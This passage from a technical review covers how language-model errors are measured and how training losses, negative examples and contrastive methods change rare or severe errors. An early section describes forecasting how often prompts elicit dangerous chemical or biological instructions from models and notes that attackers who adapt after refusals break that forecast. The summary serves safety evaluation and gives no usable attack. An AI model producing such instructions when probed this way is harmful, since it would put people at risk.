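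A related approach splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a response must pass six stages to become a failure, and one in ten of the responses that reach a stage pass it, the failure has a probability of one in a million, but each stage needs only a modest number of samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes such a method and a way to score its estimates. It notes that an estimate that is too low can hide a real danger, while one that is too high wastes the auditors' time.

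Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures that have not yet occurred. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one response shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model has refused every time may still have a probability of one in a million. Among more prompts, the riskiest one will usually have a higher probability, and the method extrapolates this increase. It assumes that

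−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants C and k from the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

If one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴, the exponent shrinks in magnitude by a third, from −6 to −4. Under the formula, it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

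| Share of prompts | Elicitation probability above |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts' scores.

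They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once. This chance is one minus the product of (1 − p) over the n prompts, where p is each prompt's elicitation probability. It can be high even if every p is small. With 100,000 prompts that each have a p of 1 in 100,000, it is 63%.

The forecasts depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to be the riskiest in the test. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because this takes much less computation than sampling many responses. But a model could give the same instructions in many other ways. They also assumed that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. Attackers who change their approach after each refusal would break this assumption.

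### Right once or right every time

A model may also fail on a question that it usually answers correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times.

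If c of the six answers are right, the accuracy on a single try is c/6. The chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. With five right answers, the single-try accuracy is 83%, but the chance of four right answers is only 5/15, or 33%. For a family of four prompts, Kelly and colleagues multiply the four chances to get the chance that all 16 answers are right.

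| | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once in 16 tries over a family | 100% |
| Right on all 16 tries | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It did so in 92.4%, so its errors were concentrated on a few prompts. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right, which are the only ones where retrying can help.

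Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the question families (four variants of one question) with any failure had a failure on only one variant. A missing skill would usually make a model fail several. Different models often failed on the same variant, so something about its wording or picture seems to be responsible. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

These figures do not measure how often models fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of their test models had failed, although 16 of the 18 models in the final comparison came out after the prompts were collected. People also made errors. Individual raters working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and nobody measured how consistently they would have answered all four variants. The scores also treat all errors alike. When a model failed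 a prompt, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element about 40% of the time. An error that small might not matter in a question about mugs, but it would in one about tablets.

### Combining frequency and severity

To choose between models, a developer has to combine how often errors occur with how bad they are. Suppose three models each give 10,000 answers, and we can express the harm of every error as a number.

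| Model | Errors in 10,000 answers | Expected cost per answer | Worst case | Average cost of the worst 1% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 with a cost of 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 100 with a cost of 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 1 with a cost of 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 |

Expected cost is the sum of each error's frequency multiplied by its cost. An average MQM score is an expected cost that uses the translators' weights. Expected cost is a sensible measure when the harms are small and add up, such as the time an editor spends on corrections. It can also assign "I don't know" a lower cost than a wrong answer. But it rates the three models as equal, and users of model C may not accept one disastrous answer in 10,000, even if the other 9,999 are perfect.

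Models with similar average scores can have very different worst scores. *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Saudi dialect and deducted points for misleading statements, so scores could be negative. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 averaged 52.6% and 50.7%, but their worst scores were −44.8% and −6.2%. Each worst score comes from a single answer to one of 31 prompts, and a longer test could easily find a worse one. Since sampling can in principle produce any text, a model's true worst case is always terrible. The worst case is therefore a useful measure only when reported with a probability, as in Jones and colleagues' forecasts for the riskiest prompt.

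Tail measures lie between the two. One kind gives the share of answers at or above a chosen severity, such as *ERRORQUAKE*'s errors of severity 3 or more per million questions. It doesn't require exact costs, but it treats all errors above the threshold alike. Another kind takes the average cost of the worst answers, so it also reflects how bad they are. B and C score the same on the worst 1% of answers, because C's one disaster is averaged over 100 answers. On the worst 0.01%, B scores 10 and C scores 1,000. The developer therefore has to decide how rare an error can be and still count.

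All three measures need a test large enough to contain the errors that matter. In a test of 3,000 answers, model C has a 74% chance of making no errors, in which case all three would rank it first.

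## Can the likelihood objective itself be repaired?

Grading errors by severity takes expert time, and most training text is ungraded. Several research groups have therefore changed the loss in ways that need only the text. These changes give the model no information about harm, so they can reduce severe errors only as a side effect.

### More weight for hard tokens

Models predict rare tokens less well than common ones. *MiLe Loss* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured the gap in the 6.7-billion-parameter version of Meta's open LLaMA model. The model's perplexity was about 4.4 on the common tokens that make up 80% of a large English corpus, 13.9 on the next 15% and 15.8 on the rarest 5%.

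Focal loss is one response. It comes from object detection, where most of a picture is background and easy examples can swamp the rest. For a correct token with probability p,

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

where γ sets the strength and γ = 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. At γ = 1, a token with a probability of 90% keeps a tenth of its ordinary loss, and a token at 10% keeps nine tenths. Developers still use the method. *Data Synthesis and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Low-Resource NMT* (2026) applies it with γ = 2 to translation into Q'eqchi', a Mayan language, so that common articles and pronouns don't crowd out rare suffixes.

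Su and colleagues object that focal loss confuses difficulty with choice. After "I like playing", the words "basketball", "football" and "golf" are all fine, so each gets a modest probability and looks hard to predict. Their alternative, MiLe Loss, uses the entropy H of the model's whole prediction:

MiLe loss = −(1 + H)^γ × log p

This only partly answers their own objection, because entropy also rises when there are many good continuations. At γ = 1, the position where a model splits its probability 60/40 between "big" and "large" gets a weight of 1.67, while a position with 99% on the only right word and 1% on a dangerous falsehood gets 1.06.

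Su and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens. At 6.7 billion parameters, MiLe Loss raised the average score on eight common-sense benchmarks from 58.7% to 59.7%, and accuracy on TriviaQA from 17.1% to 20.6%. Focal loss did slightly worse than cross-entropy on both. MiLe Loss lowered perplexity on the rarer tokens but raised it slightly overall. Nobody graded the wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the remaining errors are less serious.

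A token's rarity does not reliably indicate how severe an error is, because a dangerous error can consist entirely of common tokens, such as a missing "not" or a wrong digit. Focal loss also makes the last traces of such an error harder to remove. When the right token already has 99% probability, focal loss with γ = 1 cuts the gradient to about a fiftieth of its size under cross-entropy, so training almost stops correcting the remaining 1%.

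*Stop Jostling* (Turumtaev, 2025) attributes the problem with rare tokens to another part of the loss. At every position, training raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of all the others. For example, after "'Don't Worry Be Happy' by", the next word is "Bobby", for Bobby McFerrin. Lowering the score of "Bob" is useful because people often credit the song to Bob Marley, but lowering the score of "cat" teaches the model nothing about cats. Each time a common word appears, training raises its score and offsets these irrelevant reductions, but a rare word goes through many reductions between appearances.

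Turumtaev proposes ignoring, at each position, every token with a probability below p × e^(−m), where p is the probability of the correct token and m is a margin the developer chooses. Turumtaev tested this on a tiny model that predicts Shakespeare one character at a time. To create an artificial rare language, Turumtaev replaced every character in 2% of the sentences with a duplicate under a different code. With a margin of 0.6, and each token's vector stored separately so that the optimiser does not update it when it has no new gradient, accuracy on the rare language rose from 31% to 49%, while accuracy on the common language stayed at about 52%.

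As a side effect, the method leaves too much probability on irrelevant tokens below the threshold. In Turumtaev's test, this raised perplexity on the rare language from 10.7 to 19.9, and lowering the temperature brought it down to 6.2. On the medicine label, where "daily" has 68%, "twice" 30% and "hourly" 2%, a margin of 0.6 puts the threshold at 37% when "daily" comes next and 16% when "twice" does. "Hourly" is below both thresholds, so training would never push it down.

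Weights can also come from word statistics alone. Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, give a token more weight if it recurs within a passage but appears in few others, as "relativity" does in a text on physics. They wanted to stop models from reproducing training text, so they planted ten copies each of 100 passages in a fine-tuning set and measured the longest run of tokens that a model copied exactly. When they updated all the parameters of a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the new loss cut the longest run from 128 tokens to 18. When they trained only small added matrices instead, the longest run was 10 tokens under either loss. This is one of the few experiments on reweighting to report an extreme as well as an average, although it measures copying, which may or may not be harmful.

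### Less weight for hard tokens

Typing errors, mislabelled examples and falsehoods are often hard to predict, so a loss that gives hard tokens more weight also gives these errors more weight. Su and colleagues acknowledge that MiLe Loss could be harmful if too much of the data is noisy. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) compared original tokens with replacements at 128 positions. Under GPT-2-large, the original tokens had a mean loss of 4.0, plausible replacements 6.6 and random replacements 17.4. But the two kinds of replacement did similar damage when models trained on them. A wrong token also harms training when the model has to predict later words from it, and the token's own loss does not reflect this harm.

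Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, had earlier taken the opposite approach and dropped the hardest examples. They trained models to write headlines for news articles. They checked 300 of the human-written headlines by hand and found that 35% contained facts, such as the day of the week, that were missing from the text the model would see. A model can learn to write such headlines only by learning to make up facts. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for headlines that followed from the text, so a high loss was a usable sign of a bad example. Kang and Hashimoto first trained on all the examples, then skipped the 60% with the highest loss.

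Crowd workers rated how much of the information in each headline was in the article. The new method averaged 3.79, compared with 3.63 for human headlines and 3.51 for ordinary training with beam search, which looks for a highly probable output. The new method also included a filter that selected from the most probable tenth of the model's headlines, so the improvement cannot be attributed to truncation alone. The averages also do not show whether the worst inventions became rarer.

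A loss that shifts weight between tokens can change the probabilities that even a perfect learner would predict. The table gives the probabilities that minimise three losses when a text has only two possible continuations. The loss 1 − p gives hard tokens much less influence than cross-entropy does.

| Loss | Text has 70% "daily", 30% "twice" | Text has 98% "daily", 2% "hourly" by misprint |
|---|---|---|
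| Cross-entropy | 70% and 30% | 98% and 2% |
| Focal loss, γ = 1 | 62% and 38% | 90% and 10% |
| 1 − p | 100% and 0% | 100% and 0% |

A model trained with focal loss produces the misprint five times as often as it appeared in the training text. Training with the loss 1 − p removes the misprint, but would also remove a correct instruction that applied to 2% of patients.

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that which loss works better in fine-tuning depends on what the model already knows. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, already specialised in mathematics, on worked solutions. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 22.7% with cross-entropy, 36.5% with 1 − p, and 38.2% with cross-entropy that ignored every token the model gave a probability below 20%. In medicine, cross-entropy and 1 − p did about equally well. Cross-entropy was best on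 puzzles with letters drawn in keyboard characters, a format absent from pretraining.

Before fine-tuning, the mathematics model gave the tokens of its training solutions an average probability of 0.81, compared with about 0.5 for medicine and 0.01 for the puzzles. An improbable token is more likely to be noise or an arbitrary choice of wording if the model is usually right in that field, whereas a model that predicts the field poorly has to learn the improbable tokens. Rare facts call for caution, because a model that is strong in a field may still give a low probability to a true statement that rarely appeared in its training data. The benchmark scores do not show whether the model lost any such facts.

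### Another distance between model and data

Kang and Hashimoto justified dropping examples with a different measure of fit, the total variation distance. For the true distribution P and the model's distribution Q, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Total variation distance (TV) runs from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities that the human and model distributions give to any set of outputs. A model's rate of any error can therefore exceed the human rate by at most TV.

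Kang and Hashimoto illustrate the difference between KL divergence and total variation by fitting a single bell curve to data with one large cluster and one small, distant cluster. Minimising KL divergence forces the model to cover every example, so the curve stretches across both clusters and puts probability in the empty space between them. Minimising total variation keeps the curve on the large cluster.

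They also prove that dropping a fraction c of the data still limits the total variation:

TV² ≤ ½ KL + 2c + c²

where KL is the divergence on the data that remains. If c is 0.01 and the fit to the remaining data is perfect, TV is at most 0.14. At 0.6, the fraction they dropped for headlines, the limit is above 1 and guarantees nothing. The case for truncation there rests on the ratings.

In the earlier example of the synonyms and the dangerous falsehood, total variation would give the synonyms 1,000 times as much weight as the falsehood, compared with about 200 times under KL divergence.

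Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, adapted the measure to individual tokens. They approximate the unknown true probabilities by blending the token that came next with the model's own prediction. This leads to cross-entropy with a weight on each token:

weight = p / (γ + (1 − γ) × p)

At γ = 0, every weight is 1. At γ = 0.1, about the best value for translation, a token with a probability of 50% has a weight of 0.91 and a token at 1% has a weight of 0.09. With these weights, a perfect learner would drop the 2% misprint altogether and turn a 70/30 split into about 74/26. Minimizing exact total variation would preserve both distributions, so the approximation causes this distortion.

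The method raised BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with a human translation, from 34.3 to 35.1. On stories, it raised a score for similarity to human writing from 56.4 to 64.6. Loss truncation scored only 45.4 on stories. It dropped long stories because their many tokens add up to a high loss, so the model learned to write stories that were too short.

Ji and colleagues also ran a test closer to a worst case. They generated training text from a small model, so they knew the true probability of every sentence. They then corrupted sentences in 30 steps by repeating or replacing words or deleting the last one, and recorded how far the trained model overestimated the probability of the result. The largest overestimate for each sentence grew with length under ordinary training but stayed nearly constant with their method. The excess error they attribute to exposure bias fell from 40.1%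 to 8.6%. However, they averaged the largest overestimates over many sentences, and most of the corrupted image captions would seem nonsensical to a reader, not dangerous.

A more recent method leaves the distance aside and changes how strongly training concentrates probability. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, start by rewriting cross-entropy as reinforcement learning. Imagine that the model draws one token at each position. A reward of 1/p for drawing the right token, and nothing for any other, has the same average effect as cross-entropy. The reward is larger for an improbable token because the model draws it less often. Wu and colleagues replace 1/p with

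reward = (1/p)^((1 − p)^β)

If the right token has a probability of 50%, the ordinary reward is 2. Setting β to −0.25 raises the reward to 2.28, which concentrates probability on the right token, while setting β to 0.5 lowers it to 1.63, which leaves the prediction more diverse. The objective can also give a reward of −0.1 to any wrong token outside the 100 most probable, or +0.1 to the wrong tokens among those 100.

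They pretrained models of up to 20 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, continued with another 100 billion, and finished with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The more precise settings (β = −0.25 or the penalty on improbable tokens) generally did better, although diverse predictions might be expected to help by improving coverage. These settings also did well when the models had 64 attempts per problem, so the extra precision had not ruined coverage. The benefit seems to require a larger model, since at 1 billion parameters the average score after pretraining was 31.4% with β = −0.25 and 31.6% with cross-entropy.

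The penalty on improbable tokens does not apply to the most likely residual errors. A token with a probability of 2% always ranks among the top 50, so "hourly" would not be penalized, and under the alternative setting it would receive the bonus. Wu and colleagues measured average accuracy, majority votes and the chance of at least one success in many attempts, none of which measures how bad the wrong answers were.

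### Matching whole continuations

Every loss described so far still scores one token at a time, after context that somebody else wrote. Energy-based fine-tuning, the method of Jelassi and colleagues, has the model write short continuations of its own and compares them with real text. From a point in a training text, the model samples several continuations of eight tokens. A frozen copy of the original model then processes each sample and the true continuation, and its internal activations at three depths give a vector for each. The reward for a sample is

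reward = 2 × (similarity to the true continuation) − 2 × (average similarity to the other samples)

where similarity is the dot product of two vectors. The model then trains on these rewards by reinforcement learning, usually alongside a small amount of ordinary cross-entropy training.

The subtraction stops the model from always writing the most typical continuation. Suppose real labels have "daily" 70% of the time and "twice" 30%, and the two words have orthogonal vectors of length one. If the model nearly always writes "daily", the average reward for "daily" is about 2 × 0.7 − 2 × 1, or −0.6, while the average for "twice" is about 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. Training therefore shifts probability towards "twice" until the model matches the 70/30 split, where both rewards average zero.

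In the same simplified setting, "hourly", with a probability of 2%, would receive an average reward of only −0.04, and only in the one sample in 50 where it appears. Jelassi and colleagues strengthen such weak signals by rescaling the vectors so that less common features count for more. But an error that is never sampled receives no penalty, however harmful it is.

The baselines for the method were supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a checkable reward. The reward was passing all the unit tests for code and the BLEU score for translation. The coding model had 1.5 billion parameters and the translation model had 1 billion. COMET is an automatic score for translation quality.

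| Method | Coding: validation cross-entropy | Coding: solved in one try | Coding: solved within 16 tries | Translation: validation cross-entropy | Translation: COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.338 | 42.4% | 71.5% | 1.870 | 0.644 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.289 | 45.5% | 72.8% | 1.782 | 0.717 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.774 | 51.0% | 75.2% | 2.454 | 0.697 |
| Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning | 0.389 | 52.9% | 74.9% | 2.311 | 0.724 |
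| Energy-based fine-tuning | 0.207 | 51.0% | 77.1% | 1.670 | 0.725 |

Energy-based fine-tuning reached a lower cross-entropy on held-out text than supervised fine-tuning, which minimises cross-entropy directly. On coding, it did so even without a cross-entropy term in its objective, reaching roughly 0.25. Supervised fine-tuning had therefore not found the best available fit to new text, and part of the apparent fault in the likelihood objective may lie in how it is optimised. The comparison does not hold computation equal, since sampling continuations makes each energy-based update slower.

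Reinforcement learning improved the coding results but made the cross-entropy much worse than the base model's. When it followed a first round of supervised fine-tuning, it also solved the most problems in one try. However, it needs a way to check the model's code, and raw code from the web comes without tests. Models trained on such code solved 52.4% of benchmark problems in one try with energy-based fine-tuning and 46.7% with supervised fine-tuning, although their cross-entropies were almost identical (0.499 and 0.501).

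Jelassi and colleagues think the vectors help because they capture meaning, but their own tests only modestly support this. Replacing the frozen copy with a randomly weighted network hurt the results only a little, and using a larger pretrained network did not improve them. The gains held for models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The method also matched the vectors of real text better than rival methods did on continuations much longer than eight tokens, which suggests that it reduces exposure bias.

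None of these scores measures how severe an error is. The closest evidence is sample outputs that Jelassi and colleagues chose to show how each method tends to fail. Supervised fine-tuning produced a function meant to count overlapping matches in a string, but it missed the overlaps. Reinforcement learning produced code that called an undefined function. Each counts as one failure in the pass rate, although the undefined function stops the program with an error message, while the faulty count runs normally and returns a wrong number.

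## What does training on known wrong outputs add?

A negative example is an output, known to be wrong or worse than an alternative, that training makes less probable. Negative examples add information about which improbable continuations are dangerous. Reweighting the likelihood loss cannot add this information, because the training text contains only what people wrote. Developers can obtain negative examples without asking anyone to choose between outputs, by corrupting correct text, taking the wrong options from a multiple-choice test, or keeping answers that fail an automatic check.

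### What a correct example leaves open

When the next word in a training text is "daily", cross-entropy lowers the score of every other token in proportion to the probability the model gives it. In the medicine-label model, the pushes are +0.32 on "daily", −0.30 on "twice" and −0.02 on "hourly", so "twice", a correct alternative, is pushed down 15 times as hard as "hourly", which is dangerous. Over many labels, the pushes on "twice" cancel out because it is sometimes the next word, while those on "hourly" slowly add up.

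A negative example containing "hourly" identifies the one token whose probability should be lowered. It doesn't identify a replacement, so the other tokens share the probability that "hourly" loses. Developers can also account for severity by training against "hourly" and ignoring the harmless misspelling "dialy", or by giving "hourly" a larger weight.

### Why lowering the log-likelihood fails

The obvious way to use a known wrong output is to add its log-likelihood, log p, to the loss, so that training lowers its probability. Huang, Li and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Large Margin Neural Language Model* for speech recognition, where a language model helps choose between candidate transcripts. Their model gave a transcript containing "a decade as concerns" about 48 times the probability of the correct one, which contained "its defeat is confirmed". The words "a decade as" occurred 2,280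 times in its training text, and "its defeat is" only 24 times.

They trained the model to raise the likelihood of correct transcripts and lower that of wrong ones. The loss fell below zero and kept falling, but the model got no better at telling the two apart. They then used a loss with a floor:

loss = max(0, τ − [log p(correct) − log p(wrong)])

With the margin τ set to 1, the loss reaches zero once the correct transcript is about 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one, and training stops widening the gap. On a test set of sentences read from a newspaper, the new model lowered the word error rate to 5.6%, compared with 6.3% for a model adapted to the same material by likelihood training. But the new model predicted text much less well, with a perplexity of 564 against 158 for the adapted model. This matters little for ranking transcripts, but would matter for a model that has to generate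 text.

### The unlikelihood loss

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed a loss for models that write:

unlikelihood loss = −log(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the unwanted token. The loss is zero when p is zero. Its gradient is the gradient of log p multiplied by p/(1 − p), so the two methods push in the same direction but with different strength. At a probability of 50% they push equally hard. At 2%, unlikelihood pushes only 1/49 as hard, and its push fades away as the token becomes rarer. Lowering log p pushes at nearly full strength however improbable the token already is.

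The medicine label example shows how this affects the correct words. Suppose real labels have "daily" 70% of the time and "twice" 30%, and every update also includes "hourly" as a negative example with the same weight. The table gives the probabilities after ten updates applied directly to the three scores, with a step size of 1.

| Training | "daily" | "twice" | "hourly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 68% | 30% | 2% |
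| Cross-entropy alone | 69.2% | 29.2% | 1.5% |
| Cross-entropy and unlikelihood | 69.7% | 29.1% | 1.2% |
| Cross-entropy and lowering log p | 99.2% | 0.8% | almost 0% |

Lowering log p removes the dangerous word "hourly" but nearly removes the correct word "twice" too. With equal weights, each update raises the score of "daily" by 0.7 and that of "twice" by 0.3, whatever their current probabilities, so the gap between their scores grows without limit. With unlikelihood, training settles at 70% for "daily", 30% for "twice" and 0% for "hourly". It does so slowly because unlikelihood pushes least on rare errors, the kind that likelihood training tends to leave. A larger weight on unlikelihood speeds this up without changing the final probabilities, as long as "hourly" is never correct.

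Welleck and colleagues applied the loss to repetition. When their likelihood-trained model always picked the most probable word, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. The token-level version of their method treats every earlier word in the passage as a negative unless it is the actual next word. Many of these words would have been acceptable, and training lowers their probability too. If an earlier word should come next 30% of the time and is the only negative, a model that perfectly minimized the loss, with equal weights on the likelihood and negative terms, would give it a probability of about 18%.

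In the sequence-level version, the model writes 100-token continuations, and training penalises the tokens in repeated sequences. This lets training target mistakes that appear only when a model continues its own text.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 44.2% | 25.6 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 26.9 |
| Likelihood, then sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 25.4 |
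| Token-level, then sequence-level unlikelihood | 5.8% | 26.7 |

The sequence-level stage took only 1,500 updates and cut repetition by more than two thirds, while perplexity stayed almost the same. This is direct evidence that an obvious error can account for very little of the loss. With beam search, crowd workers preferred the model in the last row to the likelihood-trained one in 82% of comparisons.

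A program can detect repetition, but most serious errors are harder to find. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) extended the unlikelihood loss to logical flaws in dialogue, copying, and the overuse of common words. Other researchers have applied it to the exact words that annotators marked as wrong.

### Learning to tell real text from imitations

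Negatives can also come from a source that is merely different from the data, with no one deciding that any particular output is wrong. In noise-contrastive estimation, a model learns by distinguishing real examples from artificial "noise". If the model gives an example probability p_m, the noise source gives it p_n, and there are ν noise examples for every real one, the estimated chance that the example is real is

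h = p_m / (p_m + ν × p_n)

Training raises log h on real examples and log(1 − h) on noise. If the noise comes from the original medicine-label model, one noise example in 50 contains "hourly", and each of these directly lowers the probability of "hourly".

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) proved in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* that the estimate converges to the data distribution if the model can represent that distribution and the noise source can produce everything that occurs in the data. The method therefore has the same ideal solution as cross-entropy, which includes any falsehoods that people wrote in the data.

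The choice of noise affects how much the model learns from a limited sample. Noise very unlike the data makes the task too easy, so the model doesn't have to learn much about the data's structure. Gutmann and Hyvärinen show that when the noise has the same distribution as the data, the variance of the estimates for ordinary normalised models is twice the theoretical minimum with one noise example per real one, and 1.1 times the minimum with ten.

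Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, used the same principle to correct a finished language model without changing it:

P(x) = P_LM(x) × exp(−E(x)) / Z

Here P_LM is the language model's probability for a whole continuation x, E is a learned "energy", and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A second network learns E by classifying continuations as real or written by the language model. If this network gives "hourly" an energy of 3 and the other words zero, the probability of "hourly" falls from 2% to about 0.1%. Because the network scores finished continuations, it can use later words to evaluate earlier ones, which a model that predicts one token at a time can't do.

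To generate text, a program samples many continuations from the language model and picks one at random, favouring those with low energy. In tests on news articles, the corrected model had a perplexity of about 12.4, compared with 13.9 for an ordinary language model with the same total number of parameters. Evaluators preferred its continuations for 56% of 333 prompts. The gain is modest, but in a separate comparison evaluators showed no clear preference for a larger ordinary model over a smaller one, even though the larger model's perplexity was nearly two points lower.

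The correction can only choose among outputs that the language model produces. Deng and colleagues sampled 10,000 continuations for each prompt in the human evaluation, and they warn that the search would become hopelessly inefficient with a poor language model. The classifier could also succeed with such a model just by spotting crude flaws, so the correction would mostly make the worst samples less likely. That could still be useful to a developer concerned with severe errors, if the worst samples by this measure were also the most harmful. *Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation* (2024) applies the same correction to models that fill in many tokens at once, where it helps the tokens fit together.

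### Do plausible mistakes teach more?

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, separated the effects of right and wrong answers by training two small add-on networks for the same base model, Mistral-7B. One learned to predict correct answers to multiple-choice questions and the other learned to predict wrong ones. The combined system, called Likra, picks the option with the highest value of

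score = log p(answer | trained on right answers) − log p(answer | trained on wrong answers)

On ARC, a set of school science questions, the base model scored 60.0%. Fine-tuning on 6,615 correct answers raised this to 66.3%, and adding the same number of wrong answers raised it to 81.2%. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 percentage points, while each doubling of the correct answers added less than one on average. The system did almost as well when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the network trained on correct answers with the base model.

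The wrong answers were also deliberately varied in plausibility. A near miss was another option for the same question, such as "salt water" for "Which substance is a compound?" (the right answer is table salt). An irrelevant answer came from a different science question, and an unrelated one, such as "is playing the piano", came from a different test. Near misses helped most, but even unrelated answers raised accuracy to about 70%, above fine-tuning on correct answers alone.

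A possible explanation is that training on correct answers raised their measured probability but hardly lowered that of the most plausible wrong answer. This fits, because cross-entropy only weakly pushes down any particular alternative.

Hamdan and Yuret conclude that a few hundred wrong answers can't have taught the model much science, so it must already have held the knowledge. Part of the gain may come simply from subtracting the second score, which cancels whatever makes an answer sound likely regardless of its truth, such as common wording. That would explain why unrelated answers help at all. On a second test, HellaSwag, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 96.3%, but a language model wrote that test's wrong endings, so the second network may have learned to recognise their style. Because Likra can't easily generate text, the experiment shows that training on wrong answers helps a system choose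 between given answers, but not that it makes a model write fewer falsehoods.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested plausible negatives on models that write out solutions. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to produce mathematical reasoning that looks sound but ends in a wrong answer. Their reward model scored one such solution at 3.34, compared with 3.21 for a correct solution and −3.13 for an ordinary wrong one. Using these plausible solutions as the worse outputs in preference pairs improved a 7-billion-parameter model by 2.03% on average across seven benchmarks, compared with reinforcement learning alone. No other kind of negative they tried beat reinforcement learning on all three of their models.

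### Building negatives automatically

Feng, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization*, needed nothing beyond ordinary training text. They took the human continuation of each prompt as the good output and made negatives in four ways:

- sampling a continuation from the model itself
- borrowing the continuation of another prompt
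- resampling 15% of the tokens in the human continuation
- cutting the human continuation short

For each candidate k, let r_k be its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model. With the human continuation as candidate 1, the loss is

loss = −log [ r₁^β / (r₁^β + r₂^β + … + r_K^β) ]

With 11 negatives, the fraction in brackets starts at 1/12, or 8%. If training makes the human continuation 10% more probable and each negative 10% less probable, the fraction rises to 20% at β = 5, the value Feng and colleagues used. With one negative, the formula becomes the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs.

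The loss also resembles a ranking form of noise-contrastive estimation, in which the model must pick the real example out of several. In *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, Ma and Collins (2018) proved that this form recovers the true probabilities with any number of negatives, under weaker assumptions than the yes-or-no form needs. Their proof would cover the new loss if β were 1 and every negative came from the starting model, but it doesn't cover the settings that Feng and colleagues used.

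In one experiment, OpenLlama-3B, an open model, was fine-tuned to follow instructions, and GPT-3.5 compared its responses with human ones. The model won 50.5% of comparisons when trained on likelihood alone and 56.0% when its own continuations were used as negatives. When the loss also ranked those negatives by their similarity to the human response, it won 64.3%. More than half of the gain came from this ranking, which adds information about how wrong each negative is. For the smaller GPT2-XL, the best result was only 3.5 points above likelihood training, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,000 test prompts.

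Training on automatic negatives can also make a model worse. On Wikipedia text, where the model was given only the first 15% of each passage, training against other passages' continuations lowered the win rate from 50.8% to 45.5%. Averaging this model's parameters with those of the likelihood-trained model, with 90% of the weight on the latter, gave a win rate of 53.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect that the negatives were too noisy, and they name noise as a limitation of all their synthetic negatives except those generated by the model itself.

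"Contrastive preference optimization" is also the name of a different method for translation. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, compare three translations of each sentence, one by a person, one by GPT-4 and one by their own model. Two automatic scoring models choose the best and the worst, and the loss is

loss = −log σ(β log p(best) − β log p(worst)) − log p(best)

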